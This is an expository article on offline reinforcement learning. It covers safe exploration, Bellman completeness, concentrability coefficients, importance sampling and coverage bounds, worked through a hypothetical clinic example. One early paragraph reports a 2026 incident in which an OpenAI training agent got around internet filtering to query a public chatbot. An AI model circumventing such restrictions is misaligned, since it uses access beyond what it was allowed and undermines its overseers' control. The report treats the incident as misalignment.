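# Data coverage and hardness results in offline reinforcement learning

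## The setting of offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed record of past decisions, without taking any new actions while it learns. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. Like ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, it aims to find a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. An online learner does this by trial and error. It acts, observes the result and a numerical reward, adjusts, and acts again, often many times.

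### Why give up trial and error

Learning by trial and error requires exploration, which means taking actions that seem suboptimal given current knowledge in order to gain information. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of ways machine learning systems might cause accidents, explained that exploration can be dangerous because the learner poorly understands the consequences of these actions. A bad action in a video game loses some points, but one taken by a robot helicopter may destroy it. Common exploration rules choose actions at random or treat untried ones optimistically, and neither approach avoids bad actions. This research problem is called safe exploration, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines as minimizing the harm an algorithm does while learning.

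On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on a search task without permission to use the live internet found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions through it to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run and paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, when it resumed training with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Calling the agent's behaviour exploration is an interpretation. OpenAI classes behaviour that circumvents restrictions as misalignment and says the reward signal already penalised what the agent did.

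*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed expert demonstrations as one way around the difficulty, since a learner that has them may not need to explore at all. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued more broadly for learning from whatever records exist. In medicine, one of their examples, clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained system treat a patient, and letting a half-trained one experiment is out of the question. But hospitals hold treatment histories in which physicians chose the actions. In other settings, the learner can make its mistakes in a simulator. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that this option tends to be unavailable when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, because people are hard to simulate accurately. Logs of normal operation are still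 available in these cases, and collecting them doesn't change anyone's decisions.

### A small treatment problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For example, a hypothetical clinic sees each patient twice and chooses each time between a standard and a strong drug. The reward is the patient's health score at discharge.

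| State | Drug | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (first visit) | Standard | Improved 60%, worse 40% | 0 |
| Moderate (first visit) | Strong | Improved 80%, worse 20% | 0 |
| Improved (second visit) | Standard | Discharge | 1.0 |
| Improved (second visit) | Strong | Discharge | 0.7 |
| Worse (second visit) | Standard | Discharge | 0.2 |
| Worse (second visit) | Strong | Discharge | 0.5 |

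The example assumes the Markov condition, which could fail. If the strong drug did lasting damage that the label "improved" did not record, the table would be wrong for the second visit.

A *policy* π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, here one patient. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions in an episode, here two. If a process has no fixed end, a *discount factor* γ below 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, and 1/(1−γ) serves as the horizon. For example, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about 20 decisions and γ = 0.99 to about 100.

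A policy π has two *value functions*. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state s under π, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterward. The value of always giving the standard drug is 0.2 for a patient who is worse at the second visit and 1.0 for one who has improved, so for a new patient it is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The best policy gives the strong drug first, then the standard drug to improved patients and the strong drug to the rest. Its value for a new patient is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The *suboptimality* of always giving the standard drug is the difference, 0.22.

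A policy's *occupancy* is how often it visits each state-action pair. Under the best policy, 50% of decisions fall on (moderate, strong), 40% on (improved, standard) and 10% on (worse, strong). Under the always-standard policy, 50% fall on (moderate, standard), 30% on (improved, standard) and 20% on (worse, standard). The only pair that both policies visit is (improved, standard).

The *logging policy* is how the doctors acted while the clinic kept its records. Theorists usually split these records into tuples of state, action, reward and next state, such as (moderate, standard, 0, worse) and (worse, standard, 0.2, discharged). A whole *trajectory* also shows that both tuples belong to one patient. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes data collected by running a policy, which arrive as trajectories, from tuples drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which may include states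 that the logging policy would never have reached. Some hardness results depend on this distinction.

*Sample complexity* is the number of data points needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. In the clinic example, this could be the number of tuples needed for a learned policy to have suboptimality below 0.05 with probability 95%.

### The Bellman equation and the Bellman update

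The value of a decision now is the immediate reward plus the value of wherever it leads. That is the Bellman equation. For the optimal policy, whose value function has the symbol $Q^\star$, it reads

$$Q^\star(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^\star(s',a')\big],$$

where s′ is the next state. For a fixed policy π, the average over π's own choices takes the place of the maximum. In the clinic (with γ = 1, since episodes end) the equation gives $Q^\star$(moderate, strong) = 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and $Q^\star$(moderate, standard) = 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

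The Bellman *update*, written $\mathcal{T}$, applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function f to produce a new function $\mathcal{T}f$. It leaves only its fixed point, $Q^\star$, unchanged. If f is zero everywhere, one update gives the correct second-visit values, and another gives the correct first-visit values. In a discounted problem, each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95, less than 1% of that error remains after a hundred updates.

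All this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. A learner with only tuples can approximate the update by regression. For each tuple it computes the target r + γ max f(s′), then it fits a function of state and action to those targets. Repeating this step gives *fitted Q-iteration*, the theoretical prototype of several popular deep learning methods. With three states, the function can be stored as a table, but with forty laboratory values per patient no state ever recurs, so the learner has to search a restricted *function class* F, such as all linear functions of the measurements or all functions that a given neural network can represent.

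### Realizability and Bellman completeness

*Realizability* means that F contains the target function, here $Q^\star$. *Bellman completeness* means that for every f in F, the updated function $\mathcal{T}f$ is also in F. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, observe that for a finite class, completeness implies realizability. They also observe that adding functions to F preserves realizability but can easily break completeness, because F must then also contain the update of each added function.

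In the clinic example, a class whose only member is $Q^\star$ is complete. We then add a function $f$ that greatly overestimates the value of the standard drug for patients who are worse.

| State and drug | $Q^\star$ | f | $\mathcal{T}f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, standard | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Moderate, strong | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Improved, standard | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Improved, strong | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
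| Worse, standard | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Worse, strong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column matches neither of the others, so the larger class still contains $Q^\star$ but is no longer complete. Fitted Q-iteration can then return a suboptimal policy. Suppose the doctors choose by coin toss at the first visit, and at the second give the standard drug to 5% of the patients who are worse. Starting from $f$, fitted Q-iteration picks whichever member of the class is closer to $\mathcal{T}f$ on the data. The mean squared distance from $\mathcal{T}f$ is about 0.004 for $f$, whose one large error is on a pair that makes up 0.75% of the tuples, and 0.008 for $Q^\star$, which differs from $\mathcal{T}f$ on the common first-visit pairs. The algorithm therefore picks $f$ in every round, however many records there are. The resulting policy gives worse patients the standard drug and earns 0.84, when 0.90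 was possible.

Adding $\mathcal{T}f$ to the class fixes this, since the next update leads from $\mathcal{T}f$ to $Q^\star$, but doing so requires knowing the transition probabilities. Jiang and Xie describe a general form of this fix for a modeller who can list a limited set of MDPs that includes the true one. The modeller adds the updates of every function under every listed MDP, and repeats this for about as many rounds as the horizon. Certain structured MDPs also satisfy completeness by construction. Outside such cases it is hard to know whether a given class is complete, and using a bigger network when the fit is poor, as is common in supervised learning, may make matters worse. The algorithm can also diverge, which is worse than getting stuck. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the policy-evaluation version of the method diverges even with infinite data,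 exact optimization and a one-parameter linear class that contains the right answer.

### What a held-out set can measure

In supervised learning, we can estimate a trained classifier's error rate by running it on held-out labelled examples and counting its mistakes. With 10,000 held-out images, the standard bound puts the true error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured rate with 95% probability, provided the classifier and the images were chosen independently of each other. This method works because an image's label does not depend on the classifier's prediction.

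A treatment record contains the outcome of the drug that the doctor gave and nothing about the other drug. If the doctors always gave the standard drug, held-out records give a very good estimate of that policy's value, but they don't show which drug the best policy would give first.

Randomness in the logging policy makes it easier to evaluate other policies, but it helps less as the number of decisions grows. If the doctors had chosen the drug by coin toss at both visits, a quarter of the records would agree with any fixed assignment of drugs to states, and the average return in those records would be a fair estimate of that assignment's value. With twenty visits per patient, only about one record in a million would agree. This is why off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a policy's value from data that another policy collected, is a research problem in its own right.

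A low error rate on held-out states can also be misleading, as Levine and colleagues show with a result from imitation learning. Suppose an expert labels every state in the data with the correct action, and a classifier trained on these labels errs on a fraction ε of similar states. The best possible bound on its expected mistakes over an episode of H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner can instead run its own policy and get labels for the states it reaches, the bound grows as Hε. For H = 20 and ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the bounds are 4 mistakes and 0.2 mistakes. The first bound is larger because one mistake can lead the policy into states unlike any in the data, where the 1% error rate no longer applies and the mistakes may continue until the episode ends.

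A learner can avoid the one-in-a-million problem by estimating Q for each state and action and linking the estimates with the Bellman equation. Patients reach the same few states by many routes, so the learner only needs enough tuples for each state-action pair, whatever route led there. In a large state space, however, it must choose its estimate of Q from a function class, and the estimate can be no better than the best function in that class.

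### What the data contain and what the class can express

Chen and Jiang prove a guarantee for fitted Q-iteration in which both matters appear. If F is finite and Bellman complete, then with probability at least 1−δ, and after enough rounds, the suboptimality of the learned policy is at most a fraction ε of the largest possible return, provided that the number of tuples is of the order of

$$n \approx \frac{C\,\ln(|F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

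Here |F| is the number of functions in the class, and C is the largest ratio between how often any policy visits a state-action pair at some step and how often the data include it. Halving ε quadruples the required sample size, and doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by sixteen. Enlarging the class has a smaller effect, since the sample size grows only with the logarithm of |F|, as long as the class remains complete.

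C is a property of the data, and no choice of function class can make up for a bad value of C. In the earlier example, the doctors always gave the standard drug at the first visit. Suppose the learner knows everything about the second visit, and consider a second world in which the strong drug makes every new patient worse. Both worlds generate the same records, so any algorithm must prescribe the strong drug at the first visit with the same probability p in both. Its expected loss is 0.1(1−p) in the first world and 0.3p in the second, so the larger of the two is at least 0.075 for every p. This kind of result is called an *information-theoretic lower bound* and applies to every algorithm, regardless of computing power.

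Completeness, by contrast, concerns how the function class fits the MDP. In the clinic example with the stray function f, fitted Q-iteration failed even with unlimited records of every state and drug. That example rules out only one algorithm. Whether any other algorithm could succeed with realizability alone is a harder question, and Chen and Jiang conjectured that none could. Che describes how theorists work on such questions. They start with weak assumptions on the data and the class and look for a counterexample that defeats every algorithm. They then strengthen the assumptions until some algorithm succeeds, and weaken them again until they find the next counterexample.

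## How coverage of one policy is measured

In Chen and Jiang's guarantee, C is a worst-case ratio over all policies. Such a ratio is easier to understand for a single policy π, whose expected return J(π) we want to estimate from records produced by the logging policy $\pi_D$.

### Reweighting whole trajectories

Importance sampling multiplies the return of each recorded trajectory by how much more likely π was than $\pi_D$ to produce it. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves a product of action probabilities:

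$$w = \frac{\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)}{\pi_D(a_0 \mid s_0)} \times \cdots \times \frac{\pi(a_{H-1} \mid s_{H-1})}{\pi_D(a_{H-1} \mid s_{H-1})}.$$

The estimate of J(π) is the average of w times the return over the n trajectories. Its expected value is J(π) if $\pi_D$ gives some probability to every action π might take. In the clinic's coin-toss records, the quarter that match the best policy get weight 2 × 2 = 4 and the rest get weight 0. The matching records have an average return of 0.90, so the estimate averages ¼ × 4 × 0.90 = 0.90.

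This method needs no function class and works even if the Markov condition fails. It also lets people compare trained policies on held-out trajectories, much as they compare classifiers on held-out images. Companies use it for problems with a single decision per episode, such as choosing which news article to show a visitor.

With many decisions, the weights become a problem. Let $C_A$ be the largest value of $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_D(a \mid s)$ in any one step, so that w is at most $C_A^H$. The average of w under the logging policy is 1, so the average of w² is also at most $C_A^H$. If $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, then the variance of one reweighted return is at most $V_{\max}^2 C_A^H$, and averaging n independent trajectories divides it by n. A standard concentration inequality then gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

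$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C_A^H \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where ≲ hides a constant factor.

For H = 20 and $C_A$ = 1.05, the term $C_A^H$ is only 2.7, but $C_A$ is this small only for policies that act almost exactly as the doctors did. For $C_A$ = 2, the term is about a million. If we design the logging policy without knowing which policy we will need to evaluate, we can do no better than choosing actions uniformly at random, and $C_A$ can then be as large as the number of actions. If the logging policy never randomizes, $C_A$ is infinite for any policy that departs from it. Jiang and Xie note that the usual refinements of importance sampling have the same exponential dependence on H. They also warn that an asymptotic analysis would not show this dependence, because the estimate converges to the truth as n goes to infinity.

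### A loop with one state

Jiang and Xie show how wasteful this is with an MDP that has one state and two actions. Suppose the logging policy chooses uniformly at random for 20 steps, π always chooses the first action, and each action gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. A trajectory consisting only of the first action has weight $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576, and every other trajectory has weight 0. A dataset of 1,000 trajectories has only about a 0.1% chance of containing at least one with positive weight, and if it contains none, the estimate is zero regardless of the rewards.

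But those 1,000 trajectories contain about 10,000 uses of the first action, enough to estimate its average reward to within about 0.01 with 95% probability, and so the return of π to within about 0.2 out of a maximum of 20. The first action makes up all of π's decisions and half of those in the data, so the ratio between these proportions is 2 for any episode length.

All of the roughly one million action sequences of length 20 pass through the same state, but importance sampling treats each one as a separate branch of a tree.

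### The concentrability coefficient

Write $d^\pi$ for the occupancy of π and $d^D$ for the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. The *concentrability coefficient* of π is

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},$$

where 0/0 counts as 0 and any positive number divided by 0 counts as infinity. For a discounted problem, $d^\pi$ gives step t the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so that the weights sum to one.

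For the best policy in the clinic, with doctors who toss a coin at both visits, the ratios are as follows.

| State and drug | Share of decisions under the best policy | Share of the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, strong | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Improved, standard | 40% | 17.5% | 2.3 |
| Worse, strong | 10% | 7.5% | 1.3 |
| All other pairs | 0% | 50% | 0 |

So $C_\pi$ is about 2.3, while the largest trajectory weight is 4. With twenty visits, the largest trajectory weight would be about a million, but $C_\pi$ could stay small if patients kept moving among a few states.

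$C_\pi$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions agree. It depends on the policy as well as the records. In the earlier example of fitted Q-iteration getting stuck, the pair (worse, standard) makes up only 0.75% of the data but 20% of decisions under the always-standard policy, so that policy has a coefficient of more than 26. The best policy never visits this pair, so the shortage does not raise its coefficient.

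### Why the ratio controls the error

Let f be any estimate of $Q^\pi$, and let $J_f(\pi)$ be the value it implies for π, which is the average of f over the starting state and π's first action. Let $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ be the Bellman update for the fixed policy π. The *Bellman error* of f at a state-action pair is the value of $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$ at that pair.

Now follow π from the start. At step t, the expected Bellman error is

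$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_t,a_t)] - \mathbb{E}[r_t] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})].$$

Multiply this by $\gamma^t$ and add over all steps. The last term at each step cancels the first term at the next. Only the very first f term survives, which is $J_f(\pi)$, and the rewards add up to J(π). This gives the telescoping lemma:

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\big].$$

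We can check the lemma on the stray function f from the clinic example, which values the standard drug for worse patients at 0.9 when its true value is 0.2. For the always-standard policy, f implies a value of 0.96, which is 0.28 above the true value of 0.68. The only nonzero Bellman error under this policy is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, at a state-action pair that makes up 20% of its decisions. Each episode has two decisions, so with H = 2 in place of 1/(1−γ), the lemma gives the same difference, 2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.28.

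A good estimate of J(π) needs a function whose average Bellman error under $d^\pi$ is small. Making the average small on the learner's data, which come from $d^D$, isn't enough, because positive and negative errors can cancel on the data without cancelling under π. For example, if the Bellman error of f is 0.1 at one state-action pair and −0.1 at another, and the data contain both equally often, the average is zero, but it is 0.1 under a policy that visits only the first pair. Squared errors can't cancel, so Bellman residual minimization chooses the f in F with the smallest mean squared Bellman error on the data.

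Estimating that quantity takes care because each tuple contains only one next state. The obvious estimate is the squared gap between f(s,a) and r + γf(s′,π), but this also includes noise from the random next state. In records from doctors who always gave the standard drug, the true value function (0.68 for moderate patients, 1.0 for improved and 0.2 for worse) has zero Bellman error but a mean squared gap of 0.077. A wrong function with values 0.70, 0.90 and 0.40 has a mean squared gap of only 0.041, because its second-visit values are closer together and add less noise. Minimizing the gap would therefore pick the wrong function even with unlimited data.

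Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, proposed a correction. For each candidate f, a second regression predicts r + γf(s′,π) from the state and action, and the squared error that remains is an estimate of the noise, which the learner subtracts. The correction works if the second regression can represent $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ for every f in F. If it uses F itself, this condition is Bellman completeness for π. The chosen function $\hat f$ then satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

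$$\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(\hat f - \mathcal{T}^\pi \hat f)^2\big] \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}^2 \ln(|F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

It remains to get from $d^D$ to $d^\pi$. No pair is more than $C_\pi$ times as frequent under π as in the data, and squared errors are never negative, so the mean squared error under π is at most $C_\pi$ times the mean squared error on the data. The absolute value of an average is at most the root mean square. Putting these together with the telescoping lemma,

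$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \ln(|F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

To compare this with importance sampling, take two actions, uniform logging, $C_\pi$ = 2 as in the loop, a class of a million functions, and a target error of 5% of $V_{\max}$ with probability 95%. Ignoring constants, the bounds give these sample sizes:

| Horizon | Importance sampling | Bellman residual minimization |
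|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 billion trajectories | 5.4 million tuples (270,000 trajectories) |
| 40 | 1,300 trillion trajectories | 22 million tuples (540,000 trajectories) |

Doubling the horizon multiplies the first requirement by a million and the second, counted in tuples, by four. Even the second is pessimistic for an easy problem. In the loop, simple averaging over 1,000 trajectories gave an error of 1% of the maximum return. The second requirement is larger because the bound must hold for every problem that satisfies the assumptions, including those where small errors add up over the whole episode.

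The policy-evaluation version of fitted Q-iteration has a similar guarantee, but it requires the data to cover each step of π separately. At the first visit, the best policy gives every patient the strong drug. That state-action pair makes up 25% of the data, so its ratio is 4, compared with 2 when the two visits are pooled. Treating the visits separately raises the largest ratio from 2.3 to 4.6.

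### Where the coefficient came from

The coefficient came from an attempt to make older error bounds usable. Those bounds depended on the largest error at any state. If each approximate Bellman update is within ε of the correct one at every state, the classical bound on the eventual suboptimality is 2γε/(1−γ)², which is 760ε for γ = 0.95. But regression minimizes an average squared error, which can be small even when the error at a rare state is large. *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (Munos, 2003) replaced the largest error with quadratic averages, and *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) did the same for value iteration.

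With N equally weighted states, the largest error is at most √N times the root mean square error, a factor of 1,000 for a million states. Munos (2007) replaced this crude factor with the square root of a "concentration coefficient". This coefficient bounds how far the distribution of future states under any policy can exceed the distribution used in the regression. Its square root enters by the same argument that produced $\sqrt{C_\pi}$ in the bound on J(π).

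The gain depends on how random the transitions are. Very random transitions spread out future states, so a uniform regression distribution covers them well, whereas a policy can concentrate on a few states if transitions are deterministic. Munos also defined a simpler coefficient based on only one transition. In his example of a walk along a chain of N states, this coefficient equals N, so the new bound is no better than the old one, but the coefficient based on discounted future states can stay independent of N.

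These results took the regression errors as given. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, Munos and Szepesvári (2008) bounded the loss after a finite number of samples, but they assumed the learner could query a simulator. Their coefficient was a discounted average over future steps, so poor coverage late in an episode counts for less. Antos and his co-authors proved a similar bound for data from a single trajectory of a fixed policy, which is much closer to having only a hospital's records. Their bound also depends on the mixing rate, or how quickly the trajectory stops depending on where it began.

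### Coverage through a function class

One rare pair can make the maximum in $C_\pi$ large. If π spends 1% of its decisions on a pair that makes up 0.01% of the data, the ratio there is 100, even when the data match π almost perfectly elsewhere. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári showed in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* that the loss depends on the expected square of a density ratio. The corresponding quantity for a single policy is the average of $(d^\pi/d^D)^2$ over the data, and the rare pair adds only 0.01²/0.0001 = 1 to it.

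This average still treats any pattern of errors as possible. In the derivation, however, the ratio only had to translate the Bellman errors of functions in F. We can therefore replace $C_\pi$ with

$$C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}} = \max_{f \in F} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]},$$

which is never larger. If two state-action pairs always have the same Bellman error for every f in F, data on one of them will do for both.

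The telescoping lemma also involves the plain average of the Bellman error under π. Keeping that average in the numerator gives a smaller quantity again:

$$C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}} = \max_{f \in F} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]}.$$

Here errors of opposite sign may cancel under π, where they affect the estimate of J(π), but not on the data.

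Both have simple forms for a linear class, whose functions are weighted sums of d features $\phi(s,a)$. Let $\Sigma_D$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data and $\Sigma_\pi$ the same average under π. If the class is Bellman complete for π, the Bellman errors are linear too, and

$$C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}} \le \max_u \frac{u^\top \Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top \Sigma_D u}, \qquad C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}} \le \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\, \Sigma_D^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi].$$

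The first measure is small if the data vary enough in every feature direction that π uses, and the second is small if they vary enough along the mean feature vector of π alone.

A hypothetical patient with a stable chronic condition receives a dose every month. There is one state, and the doctors have always chosen between 20 mg and 40 mg by coin toss. The features are a constant 1 and z = (dose − 30)/10, so z is −1 or +1 in the data and $\Sigma_D$ is the identity matrix. The reward is a linear function of the dose, so the class of all linear functions is Bellman complete. The measures for five policies are as follows.

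| Policy | $C_\pi$ | $C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}}$ | $C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between 20 and 40 mg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 40 mg | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always 30 mg | ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between 10 and 50 mg | ∞ | 4 | 1 |
| Always 50 mg | ∞ | 5 | 5 |

The records contain no 30 mg doses, but the expected reward at 30 mg is the average of the expected rewards at 20 mg and 40 mg, so the records are as useful for this policy as for the doctors' own. A dose of 50 mg requires extrapolation. Its expected reward is 1.5 times that of 40 mg minus 0.5 times that of 20 mg, which can be estimated by a weighted average over the records, with weight 3 on each 40 mg record and −1 on each 20 mg record. The mean square of these weights, (9 + 1)/2 = 5, is $C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}}$. It measures how much the extrapolation amplifies noise.

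The two finer measures differ for the coin toss between 10 mg and 50 mg. If the learner's estimated slope is too steep by 0.1 per 10 mg, its prediction is 0.2 too low at 10 mg and 0.2 too high at 50 mg. The two errors cancel in the value of the policy, so $C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}}$ is 1. But the estimated difference between the doses is wrong by 0.4, which could mislead anyone using the same estimates to choose between them. As Jiang and Xie point out, averaged coverage guarantees that the estimate of J(π) is accurate, but not that the estimated function has the right shape.

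The conclusion about the 50 mg dose depends entirely on the assumption that the response is linear. If the drug became toxic at 45 mg, the records would look the same, and no test on them could reveal the mistake, because a straight line fits any two average rewards perfectly. Steier (2025) writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when the concentrability coefficient is infinite, consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Linearity is the further assumption in this example.

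In practice, the assumption will hold only approximately. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed how this affects a learner that chooses a policy using only mean-feature coverage. The inherent Bellman error ε is the largest distance between the Bellman update of a function in the class and the nearest function in the class. Their algorithm's shortfall against a comparator policy is at most the product of that policy's coverage parameter, a polynomial in the number of features and the horizon, and (√ε + 1/√n). Earlier results for data that cover the whole state space had ε in place of √ε. When ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which is ten times larger.

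They also proved that no algorithm can improve on √ε in general, even with two decisions, two features and four actions. Their argument starts from a comparator that, like the coin toss between 10 mg and 50 mg, randomizes between two actions, whose feature vectors are close to (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The data lie only along the average of these vectors, (0, 1), and give no information about the first coordinate. A learner that picks whichever action looks better along the known direction bases its choice on a difference of order ε, and the chosen action's unknown first coordinate may cancel nearly all of the reward. In this simple version the learner could also toss a coin, but the full construction adds states in which doing so greatly reduces its reward. The comparator in that construction is not the optimal policy, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss could be proportional to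 ε if it were.

A cruder condition, *feature coverage*, requires the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_D$ to be well above zero. If the features are bounded and the class is linear and Bellman complete, this condition bounds both finer measures for every policy. However, it ignores which directions a particular policy uses, so it can fail even when the data cover that policy well. For example, with one indicator feature per state-action pair, the smallest eigenvalue is the frequency of the rarest pair. With a million pairs, it is at most one in a million, but $C_\pi$ can still be 2.

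### When the state is hidden

Everything since the one-state loop has relied on the assumption that the recorded state determines what follows. That assumption fails if the clinic's label "improved" hides lasting damage from the strong drug. The usual model is then a partially observable MDP, in which a hidden state produces the observations. Treating the entire history of observations and actions as the state turns it back into an ordinary MDP, so the bound with $C_\pi$ applies again.

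However, the coefficient it contains is no longer small. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) compares the probability of a history under two policies. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, which leaves the product of action-probability ratios from importance sampling. If we kept the full history in the one-state loop, the ratio at the twentieth decision would again be $2^{20}$, because each history can be reached by only one path and there are no others to pool with it.

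In *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, Uehara and colleagues (2022) use the observations that follow a hidden state as a substitute for it. They look for a function of future observations and actions whose average under the logging policy, given the hidden state, equals the value of π from that state. Short futures and short histories must each contain enough information about the hidden state, and the logging policy must overlap with π. For policies that use only the current observation, this overlap is measured by a ratio over hidden states, as it would be if the learner could see them.

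Zhang and Jiang found that the resulting bound also depends on how large this function can get. If π is the logging policy, the function can be the sum of future rewards, which is at most H when each reward is at most 1. For other policies, the natural construction multiplies that sum by the importance weights of all future actions, which makes the bound exponential in H again. They obtain polynomial bounds by adding two conditions, outcome coverage and belief coverage. Outcome coverage concerns how much the two policies overlap from the current step onward, whereas coverage in an MDP concerns their overlap up to that step. Belief coverage concerns the probabilities of the hidden states given each history.

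Policies with memory add further difficulty because the coverage this method requires grows exponentially with memory length. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) reduces this requirement by grouping together histories that imply similar beliefs about the hidden state. The resulting coverage measure is never worse than the original, and in worked examples it avoids the exponential growth if the process satisfies certain smoothness conditions.

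## Covering every policy, and what that asks of the data collector

The bound with $C_\pi$ applies to a policy fixed before anyone looks at the data. A learner uses the data to choose its policy, which requires much more coverage.

### Why the data must cover the learned policy

Fitted Q-iteration ends with a function f and returns its greedy policy $\pi_f$, which takes the action with the highest f in each state. We can bound the loss of $\pi_f$ against the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ by using the telescoping lemma twice. For $\pi_f$, the updates $\mathcal{T}^{\pi_f} f$ and $\mathcal{T}f$ are the same, so $J_f(\pi_f) - J(\pi_f)$ is the average of $f - \mathcal{T}f$ under $\pi_f$, times 1/(1−γ). For $\pi^\star$, the update $\mathcal{T}^{\pi^\star} f$ is never larger than $\mathcal{T}f$, so $J(\pi^\star) - J_f(\pi^\star)$ is at most the average of $\mathcal{T}f - f$ under $\pi^\star$, times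 the same factor. Since $\pi_f$ is greedy, $J_f(\pi^\star)$ is at most $J_f(\pi_f)$. If b stands for the difference $f - \mathcal{T}f$, adding these up gives

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_f) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}}[b] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^\star}}[b]}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first average is large if f overvalues what its own greedy policy does, and the second is far below zero if f undervalues what the optimal policy does. In the clinic, the stray function f overvalues the standard drug for worse patients by 0.7. The optimal policy never gives them that drug, so the second average is zero. But (worse, standard) makes up 10% of $\pi_f$'s decisions, so the bound is 2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.14, compared with an actual loss of 0.06.

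That example relied on an incomplete function class, but small samples can cause the same mistake with a complete one. If (worse, standard) makes up 0.75% of the data, then 400 tuples contain about three examples of it. If health scores vary between patients, those three could by chance average more than 0.5, and the learned policy would then give the standard drug to every patient who is worse. Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose values the learner has overestimated, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where there are the fewest records.

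It is reasonable to ask that the data cover the optimal policy. But the bound also requires them to cover $\pi_f$, which depends on the accidents of the sample, so nobody knows in advance which policy it will be. The classical solution is to assume *all-policy coverage*, which means that $C_\pi$ is bounded for every policy in the class Π considered. Jiang and Xie state the resulting guarantee for a learner that evaluates every policy in Π by Bellman residual minimization and picks the one with the highest estimate, $\hat\pi$. If F is Bellman complete for every policy in Π, then with probability at least 1−δ, for any comparator policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}$ in Π,

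$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\big(\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C_\pi\big)\ln(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

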